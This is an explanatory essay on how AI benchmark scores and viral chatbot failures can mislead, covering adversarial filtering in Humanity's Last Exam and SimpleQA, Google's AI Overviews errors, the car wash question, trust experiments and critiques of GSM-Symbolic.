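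The rebound happens only once, so the filter model should score about 33% again if the builder retests it on the finished test. A different model of equal ability may score higher. If its successes were unrelated to the filter model's, the filter would not have targeted the questions it finds easy, and it would score 50%. A newer model of equal ability can therefore beat the filter model by 17 points just by making different mistakes. Real models fail many of the same questions, so the advantage would normally be smaller, but it is a good reason not to use the filter model as the baseline for progress.

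The assumption of an even spread fits Humanity's Last Exam badly. With an even spread, models that had failed each question once should have scored around 33% on a retest, but the filter models scored only 2.7% to 8.0%. Most of the questions must have been well beyond them. A more realistic example has 900 questions that a model never gets right and 100 that it gets right half the time. One round of filtering leaves 950 questions, including 50 of the uncertain ones. The model will answer about 25 of those correctly on a retest, for a score of 2.6%, almost exactly what GPT-4o got.

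Guessing could also explain scores of this size. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question contributors published a version of the exam's paper in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It reports that 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options. Random guessing on those could raise a score by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Models don't guess evenly, and the exam's builders chose the questions partly because models had picked wrong options, so the contribution may be smaller. The paper does report higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions than on the others.

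### Progress on Humanity's Last Exam

Scores have risen far above this level. The highest score in Phan and colleagues' 2025 paper was o3-mini's 13.4%, on the questions without images. The *Nature* paper gives 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5 on the full exam, each with a margin of error of less than two points. A Stanford University database of question-by-question results lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model from late 2025, at 45.7% and a system that combines several models at 52.2%. Later models have overtaken Gemini 3 Pro on many other tests, so the best single model would probably now score above 45.7%.

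The Stanford figures are rougher than those in *Nature*. They come from outside companies, cover 1,792 of the 2,500 questions, and include only 39% of the possible system-question pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 16.5% in this database, five points below its result in *Nature*. Two systems score exactly 0%, probably because of gaps in the data.

Even so, chance can't account for a rise from 13.4% to 45.7%. On 1,792 questions, random variation should move a score of 45.7% by only two or three points. The rebound can't explain the rise either, at least not directly, because neither o3-mini nor Gemini 3 Pro was used to filter the questions. The filtering may have lowered o3-mini's score indirectly, since o1 and o1-mini were used, and o3-mini shares a developer and probably much of its training with them. This effect and differences between the two sets of questions might each account for a few points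 of the 32-point gap, but hardly for all of it.

Researchers could measure how much chance contributes to a score by running each model many times and recording its success rate on every question. Correct answers that reflect knowledge would mostly recur, while lucky ones would fall on different questions in each run. Rerunning the models originally used as filters would also show how much their scores rise when the models themselves haven't improved. Their first retest scores already give a rough idea of this.

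To measure the effect of corrections to the answer key, researchers can mark a model's saved answers against both the old key and the new one. Any difference in score must come from the key, because the answers are the same. If a correction changes the question itself, the model has to answer it again. The gain of 7 to 10 points that Zhai and colleagues found suggests how large the effect could be, but it would explain part of the historical rise only if the later models were tested on a corrected exam. The exam's organisers invited corrections from the public after its release, so the early and late scores may be based on different keys.

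Leaked questions are harder to rule out. The *Nature* paper separates models released after the exam from earlier ones because the later models' developers had access to the public questions. Comparing scores on the public questions with scores on the organisers' private set would help detect leaks. Wrong answer keys can also help, because a model that reasons well should disagree with them. Frequent agreement with keys known to be wrong would suggest memorisation, as it did for GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

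Large gains on the private questions and on the 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues found sound would be the most convincing evidence of real progress. They would show that models can now answer many expert questions that earlier models could not, but not how much models have improved on typical expert questions, because the exam left out the questions that models could already answer in 2024.

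Wrong answer keys also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If Phan and colleagues' 15.4% were the true share of wrong keys, a perfect test-taker would score about 85%, and if the share were 25%, it would score 75%. A score of 45.7% is therefore somewhat more than half of that maximum.

### Apparent overconfidence

Humanity's Last Exam also requires models to state their confidence in each answer. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%. Most of the models in the *Nature* paper had calibration errors above 70%, and the paper concludes that they fail to recognise when a question exceeds their abilities.

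Filtering would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Imagine a model that states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The filter keeps only the 100 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, it will still state 90% confidence and get every question wrong, for a calibration error of 90 points. Wrong answer keys also make a model look overconfident, because it can be confident and correct but marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or keys.

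Filtering is probably not the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, still had calibration errors of 72% and 75%, and GPT-5's was 50%. These models may make some of the same confident mistakes as the models used for filtering. To measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy in ordinary use, a tester would need questions that weren't chosen because models got them wrong.

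### Google's AI Overviews and everyday errors

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are so low that few readers would mistake them for a chatbot's normal accuracy. Scores on a test with milder filtering are easier to misread. In 2026, a New York Times investigation, republished in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, used such a test to assess the AI-written summaries that Google puts at the top of many search results.

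The newspaper asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run the test. Oumi used SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as what year Bob Marley's home became a museum. It entered the questions into Google in October 2025, when the summaries ran on Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The summaries gave the correct answer 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

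The article then applied the error rate to all Google searches and reported tens of millions of errors an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If 9% of them produced a wrong answer, there would be about 51 million errors an hour.

This arithmetic is right only if every search produces an AI Overview and the summaries are wrong as often on everyday searches as on SimpleQA. Some searches produce no summary, and Oumi had to repeat some of its own for that reason. There is also good reason to doubt that the error rates are the same. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's builders chose particularly tricky questions, which at least one AI model had failed in an earlier screening.

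Suppose one in ten factual searches is as tricky as a SimpleQA question, and the summaries get 9% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate would be 1.8%, so applying 9% to every search would overstate the number of errors by a factor of five. The real proportions are unknown, but the screening almost certainly makes the summaries look worse than they are on factual questions of the same general kind.

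Google objected on similar grounds. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google" and that SimpleQA contains incorrect information. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own edition, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by at most about 3 points between the two versions. That difference is small compared with the 28% error rate Google found for Gemini 3 without search, but large compared with an error rate of 9%. If wrong answer keys accounted for 3 of the 9 points, a third of the apparent errors would be correct answers.

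Oumi's marking also adds uncertainty. A language model judged whether each summary was correct, and Oumi checked only a small sample by hand. If the model wrongly rejected 3% of correct answers, those mistakes would account for nearly a third of the reported errors. Oumi also analysed only summaries whose citations pointed to specific passages it could retrieve. The other summaries may have had a higher or lower error rate.

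The study could also have missed errors because Oumi marked only the answer to the question. A summary could get the date of the museum's opening right, make a false claim about Marley in the next sentence, and still count as correct. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 summaries both gave the right answer and had sources that supported every claim. The other 61% didn't necessarily contain errors, since an unsupported claim may well be true, but many could have contained errors that the 91% doesn't reflect.

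SimpleQA also leaves out some kinds of search that the summaries may handle badly. Its questions have short, settled answers, but people also ask Google for medical advice or about events that happened an hour ago. The article describes a man who searched for the date of Hulk Hogan's death and read that there were no credible reports of it, directly above a news story about the death. In another case, a BBC podcast host published a false claim that he was a champion hot-dog eater, and Google was repeating it within a day. SimpleQA's screening raises the error rate on the type of question it covers, but no one outside Google can say whether the rate across all searches is above or below 9%.

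The comparison between the two rounds is more reliable than either score. Oumi used the same questions in both rounds and compared only those with usable summaries from both. A wrong answer key or an unusually hard question would affect Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 in roughly the same way, so the fall in errors from 15% to 9% is decent evidence that the summaries improved on questions of this kind. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the cited sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

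Neither figure shows whether people would be better informed without the summaries. The Decoder notes that the study didn't compare them with ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes. A fair comparison would take a random sample of real searches and check what users learn from the summaries and what they learn from the links alone.

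## Viral failures and what people infer from them

The SimpleQA paper describes how its questions were screened, but when a chatbot's mistake goes viral, there is usually no record of how many people asked similar questions and got sensible answers. Suppose 10,000 people put odd questions to a chatbot and ten of them get a wrong answer. Nine of the mistakes are dull, such as a date off by a year, and one is advice to eat rocks. The person who got that advice posts a screenshot, which millions of people may see without seeing any of the other 9,999 answers.

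### The arithmetic of searching for failures

If a system fails on a share *f* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the chance is 99.995%, and the expected number of failures is ten.

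| Failure rate | 10 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

With a million attempts, all three systems are virtually certain to produce at least one failure that someone can screenshot, although one system fails 10,000 times as often as another. When enough people are looking, you can infer almost nothing about how common failures are from the fact that someone found one.

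Some questions are riskier than others, which makes a failure easier to find than if every question carried the average risk. If two questions each have a 50% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 75%. If one question always fails and the other never does, the average is still 50%, but a failure is certain. People also aim for weak spots by trying variations on a mistake that has gone viral, so the failure rate in their attempts is probably well above the rate in ordinary use.

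### Glue on pizza and Google's AI Overviews

Google made AI Overviews available to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue in pizza and gasoline in spaghetti. The Platformer newsletter article *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the feature was advising people to eat one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper The Onion. It also reported that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, but argued that the real answers were bad enough to make almost any screenshot plausible.

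Google responded on May 30 with *AI Overviews*, a blog post by its executive Liz Reid that acknowledged the rock and glue answers. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and one of the few web pages on the subject was a satirical article republished by a geological software company. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. But Google said its summaries never gave the dangerous answers that some screenshots showed about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. Quartz still reported, in an article about Reid's post, that the feature had suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

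Google encouraged people to check suspicious screenshots by running the search themselves. This can confirm that an answer is real, but failing to reproduce it doesn't show that it's fake, because Google may have fixed the problem or the system may answer differently the second time. Only Google has the records to settle most of these cases.

The post's best-known figure is that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview produced a violation of Google's content policies. These policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure how often the summaries are wrong. A summary that gets a president's religion wrong may not violate any policy. The figure also counts each different query once, however many people enter it. Even at this rate, a billion different queries could produce up to about 140 violations, enough to supply many screenshots.

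Google said only that the summaries' accuracy was on par with that of featured snippets, an older feature that shows an extract from a web page, and gave no number for either. The 2026 test in which the summaries got 91% of SimpleQA's questions right didn't cover cooking tips, so it can't show how often they still give advice like the glue recommendation. Google said it had limited the use of satire and forum posts, but nearly two weeks later Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation.

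### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Another well-known failure is a chatbot's inability to count the three r's in "strawberry". Language models process text in tokens, which are often chunks of several letters, so they don't directly receive a word's spelling. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) contrast this mistake with ChatGPT's passing performance in a business-school course on operations management. They cite a news story for the spelling mistake rather than a test that measured how often it occurs.

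The failure rate for counting the letters in a word would depend on the model, the word and whether the model spells the word out before counting. Measuring it would require several attempts at each of many randomly chosen words. Asking a current model about "strawberry" is a poor substitute because the question is now so famous that the model may have learned the answer from its training data. It could still miscount the letters in a less famous word.

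### Walking to the car wash

Researchers have tested the car wash question much more thoroughly. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began when Kevin, a user of the social network Mastodon, told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. His post about this drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum.

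In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, which sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
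| 1 to 9 | 15 | GPT-5 (7), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama models |

Altogether, the models were right in 106 of the 530 runs, a failure rate of 80%. So Kevin didn't need thousands of attempts, or even luck, to get four wrong answers. His post fairly represented how chatbots handled this question at the time, but it doesn't show how they handled everyday questions in general, because nobody knows how many other questions people had tried before this one caught on.

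Ten runs are too few to establish that a model is reliable, because a model that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A single run is even weaker evidence. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" on the first run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

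Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question through an online platform, and 71.5% chose "drive". He writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but his own results show seven models scoring above 71.5%, so the count should be 46. Some people probably clicked without thinking, but more than a quarter gave an answer that commentators had treated as something no human would say.

Small changes to the prompt can move a model's failure rate on a single question from 0% to 100%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with STAR, a set of instructions that guides the model through a problem in steps. With STAR alone, the model correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a follow-up test. With STAR inside one longer prompt, it did so in 6 of 20 trials, and with STAR inside another, it never did.

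*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigated the cause by varying the question and measuring how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer. Removing or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. All seven leaned more towards driving as the distance grew, but distance wouldn't have mattered if they had treated the car's presence as a requirement. The pattern was much the same for a trip to a coffee shop, and mentioning the car wash only shifted it somewhat towards driving. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres, although it had answered correctly in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs.

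There is weak evidence of improvement on the original question. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll on the same company's site, shows 36 of 49 models choosing to walk. In a smaller poll, also undated, Opper lists five of six choosing to drive, including GPT-5.2, which had failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs. One answer per model isn't enough to distinguish progress from chance, and a developer could also have trained a model on the viral question.

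Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested for the broader weakness with 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise among irrelevant numbers. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, and others involve lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, scored 44.5%. A model can therefore answer the viral question reliably and still make similar mistakes elsewhere.

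These scores don't estimate how often the mistakes happen in ordinary use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because they used adversarial filtering. When the filter model spotted a trap too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. The scoring is also strict, because a model fails if it notices the problem but goes along with the request. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of the questions. In further tests, models that had gone along with an impossible task could often state the relevant fact when asked about it separately, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not applied it.

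### How people react to an AI's mistakes

Some sceptics took the car wash answers as confirmation that AI isn't intelligent, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. Similar inferences work fairly well for people, since someone who can't do simple addition probably can't do calculus either. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that those abilities aren't.

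In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied how seeing an algorithm make mistakes affects people's trust in it. The algorithm was a statistical formula, not a chatbot. In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched the formula make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. The first three groups learned the true result after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the formula's would determine a cash bonus.

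People who had seen the formula's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the formula was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had only watched the formula make forecasts. Making their own forecasts and seeing the errors had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves.

The result held in three further studies that varied what people saw. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the formula's. Across all five studies, 741 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and for 83% of them the formula did better. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even those who had seen the formula do better were clearly less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

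The participants saw a random selection of forecasts, not the formula's worst one. A viral screenshot might reduce trust further, because people share absurd mistakes more readily than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect of absurdity using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real examples of Dewey's wrong answers. One group saw understandable mistakes, and the other saw strange ones that Dewey had made when the same questions were worded differently. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless.

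Dreyfuss and Raux illustrate the difference with a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. Naming the best brand of baby food is just as unhelpful and a much stranger answer.

Strange mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust 75% more. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of participants who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. The share who then used it was 1.3% compared with 3.3%, but this difference is much less certain because it is based on roughly 6 people and 15.

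Participants in the experiment saw only failures by Dewey, a chatbot, as people do when they encounter a chatbot through viral screenshots. About 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful, according to Colloquy, a podcast that covered the experiment, but the strangeness of a mistake led people to underestimate the chatbot.

### What people infer from successes

Successes can mislead people too. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. The adults did much worse on harder problems, but ChatGPT failed about 20% of problems at every level of difficulty, so its failure on an easy problem was no worse a sign than its failure on a hard one.

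The 911 people who had to predict ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. They then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one other problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, and revised a prediction. The researchers estimate that a success on a hard problem raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. In this experiment, impressive successes distorted people's expectations more than silly mistakes did.

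More experience didn't fully correct the problem. In a third experiment, 117 people assigned 60 mathematics problems to either an AI or a human and saw each result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box".

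For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds, and trained a language model to predict when people would revise their estimates.

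For randomly chosen pairs, the predicted chance that a person would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. So mistakes influence people more, although these figures measure how often people revise their estimates, not by how much. They are also the language model's predictions rather than direct survey results.

Vafa and colleagues compared these simulated expectations with the performance of eight language models. The expectations fitted GPT-4 best when wrongly trusting a model was no worse than wrongly rejecting it, but fitted it worst when wrong answers were heavily penalized, because people had become too confident in it after seeing it succeed. The reversal is small, since GPT-4 scored 0.379 under the heavy penalty and the best model scored 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1 and based on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

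A better model can still lead to more mistakes. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good at every question, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may trust it with all of calculus and get many wrong answers. A user of the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and so gets fewer wrong answers.

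### The case for hunting failures

People who search for failures find faults that don't show up in average scores. If a system gives dangerous advice on one query in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding an example. Someone who tests the kinds of query they suspect are risky may find one in an afternoon.

Before launching AI Overviews, Google tested the feature on samples of typical queries and employed testers to provoke bad answers. Users still found faults that Google had to fix. Hardly anyone searches for how many rocks to eat, so a sample of typical queries would almost never include that question. But the answer AI Overviews gave revealed a wider problem with subjects on which satire is nearly the only source. Google says that after studying the examples, it made more than a dozen technical improvements designed for broad groups of queries. The car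 wash question likewise led researchers to a family of related mistakes.

A single real failure also refutes a claim that a system never makes a certain kind of mistake, but not a claim that it is right 99% of the time, which allows for one failure in every hundred attempts. A failure on an easy task isn't good evidence that a system will fail on a harder one, as ChatGPT's results on the school problems show.

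A failure is much more informative when the person who found it also reports the exact prompt, the model version and the number of attempts. One failure in 5 attempts and one in 50,000 can produce the same screenshot, but the first suggests a much less reliable system. Attempts without a failure are useful too. If *n* independent attempts all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean attempts suggest a failure rate below about one in 1,000 for that kind of question, while the ten clean runs of the best models in Wunderlich's test are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

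## Research papers claiming that language models cannot reason

Research papers usually report the prompts, the models and the number of attempts, which viral screenshots leave out. Readers can still underestimate AI if a paper tests old models, or if its title presents a result about one kind of puzzle as a claim about reasoning in general.

### Old results cited as if they were current

Bowman illustrates underclaiming with SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a passage of text. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding misleading text to the passages led many of the best systems, but not people, to wrong answers. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on a 100-point scale. By 2019, a newer model called XLNet scored 89 on the ordinary passages and 69 on the altered ones. The 2017 experiment was sound, but later papers cited it as evidence about "current deep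 learning systems" without saying which systems it had tested.

Bowman's second kind of underclaiming starts from a conceptual argument made by Bender and Koller in 2020, that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, which they defined as the relationship between language and something outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition but points out that it doesn't predict how well a model will do at tasks carried out entirely in language. A translation program could build a rich internal model of the world and translate very well, yet still lack meaning in this sense because it had learned everything from text. Other researchers cited the argument as if it had shown that language models succeed only by exploiting biased patterns in the data, which is a claim about behaviour that only experiments could establish.

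Bowman worries about researchers stressing a system's limitations to discourage companies from using it harmfully. A company that sees the system working has little reason to believe them, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias as well. He also worries that underestimating current systems makes it harder to prepare for more capable ones.

### How far papers lag behind the models

To see how dated the research was, Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language technology. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, and a similar check of another conference later in 2021 found a lag of two years. Scores could differ greatly between model generations. BERT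 scored slightly below chance on one set of Winograd questions, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, scored 96%.

Ten papers are a small sample, but *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) has since examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. The study used an AI model to extract the details. It measured lag in capability rather than time, on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. For the 12,668 papers it could score, the median gap between the best model tested and the best one available was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

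The 10.45-point gap may be an overestimate. Most papers don't give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them, and an estimate that is too late inflates the gap. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. But those papers may come from more careful researchers who choose better models, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

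Studies that measure the lag in time also disagree about its size. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) puts the average at 6.08 quarters, or about a year and a half, by the second quarter of 2026. The lag had been growing by nearly a month every quarter, even though researchers switched to newer models. If they had kept studying the mix of model families they used in 2023, the lag would have reached almost 11 quarters. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined a hand-picked set of 40 publications and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old.

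*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out that a 500-day-old study can still be authoritative about what happened at the time, and that a 20-day-old one can mislead if it tests a single product and draws conclusions about "AI". Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI as a category rather than about the models tested. They didn't rerun the studies, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change with a better model.

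### Altered arithmetic problems in GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could still solve arithmetic word problems after the names and numbers changed. The researchers, most of them at Apple, chose 100 questions at random from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems. They turned each question into a template and generated 50 versions, keeping the solution steps the same. The 25 models saw eight worked examples before each question.

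Other versions added one or two clauses that required more work. For instance, a question about the price of a phone call might include a discount for bills over $10. The best-known version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

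These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
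| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions had little effect on the strongest models' scores, and two models in the table did slightly better than on the original questions. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The largest drop in the full results, from 50.0 to 25.6 for Gemma 7B, is doubtful. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50 and 33 on the original questions but have identical scores on the altered ones, which looks like a copying error.

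The irrelevant clauses hurt every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried giving models eight solved versions of the same question without the clause, or eight examples of other questions with irrelevant clauses. Neither helped the main models they tested, so the problem wasn't simply that the original worked examples had never shown a model how to ignore such a clause. The solved versions of the same question did help some weaker models considerably.

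The abstract of GSM-Symbolic reports that adding an irrelevant clause to a question caused drops of up to 65% "across all state-of-the-art models", but Phi-3-mini, a small model, had the largest drop. o1-preview lost about 15 points compared with its score on the altered questions without that clause. The abstract also reports that performance falls as the number of clauses grows, but o1-preview's score barely moved. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that model's robustness in an appendix. In the abstract, they hypothesise that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning", a much broader claim than school arithmetic problems can support.

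GSM-Symbolic has a better selection of questions than many tests in this field. Its 100 randomly chosen questions produced scores close to those on the full GSM8K test, and the paper reports successes as well as failures. The researchers also rechecked by hand any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, which helps to catch the wrong answer keys that adversarial filtering would keep. But they wrote the irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp to mislead models, so the scores on it don't show how often ordinary questions would cause the same mistake.

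"GSM-Symbolic" reports no results from people on its questions. It argues that we wouldn't expect the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only the names change, which is plausible. It is less clear that pupils would ignore the irrelevant clauses added to some questions, because they may also assume that a word problem contains only the numbers they need. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might wonder why the question mentions it.

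### Whether the drops are statistically significant

Gemma 2 9B got 87 of the 100 original questions right, a score with a margin of error of nearly seven points either way. Mirzadeh and colleagues first compared the scores on the 50 altered sets with this original score as if it were exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the original questions are a sample too, and that many of the drops are not statistically significant once the calculation allows for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows from the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions.

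In their view, someone who truly understands a question will get every version of it right, and someone who doesn't will get every version wrong. The score should therefore be almost the same on all 50 sets. The critics' calculation treats each answer as a draw with a fixed chance of success. If that chance is *p*, the typical variation in the score over *n* questions is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% on the altered questions, so this formula gives a variation of about 4.1 percentage points between sets of 100 questions. The actual variation was 3.0 points. The model was therefore less consistent than an ideal reasoner, whose score wouldn't vary at all, but more consistent than if it had had a 79.1% chance of getting each question right. To judge whether 3.0 points is a lot, one would need to know how much schoolchildren's scores vary on the same sets.

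In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the experiment on 20 of the models with a method that allows some questions to be harder than others. The change in performance was statistically significant for only eight. They found that the altered questions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, and that this accounted for the significant result in four of the eight. When they reworded the worked examples or had the models answer in code, five of the eight no longer showed a significant effect in any of four new formats.

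Many of the smaller drops have explanations other than an inability to reason. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and a model that saw the original questions in training would have an inflated score on them. Most models did worse on the altered questions, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were all tested on the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the altered versions, every model would appear to drop.

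However, the reanalysis can't rule out real drops of a few points, because 100 templates may be too few to detect them. It also left out OpenAI's models and didn't retest the extra or irrelevant clauses, which caused by far the largest drops. The objections therefore weaken the claim about changed names and numbers much more than the claim about irrelevant information.

All 20 models in the 2026 reanalysis came from the original 2024 list. The best model that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 failed almost half the time on their trick questions, which suggests that misleading details still cause mistakes in newer models. But those questions are adversarially filtered and differ from GSM-NoOp's, so comparing the two sets of scores can't show how much models have improved.

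### Four puzzles in The Illusion of Thinking

In 2025, several of the same Apple researchers turned to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tests that models were less likely to have seen in training and that could be made harder in small steps. They chose four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
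|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
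| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the last two with versions that do not write out long reasoning before answering. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move.

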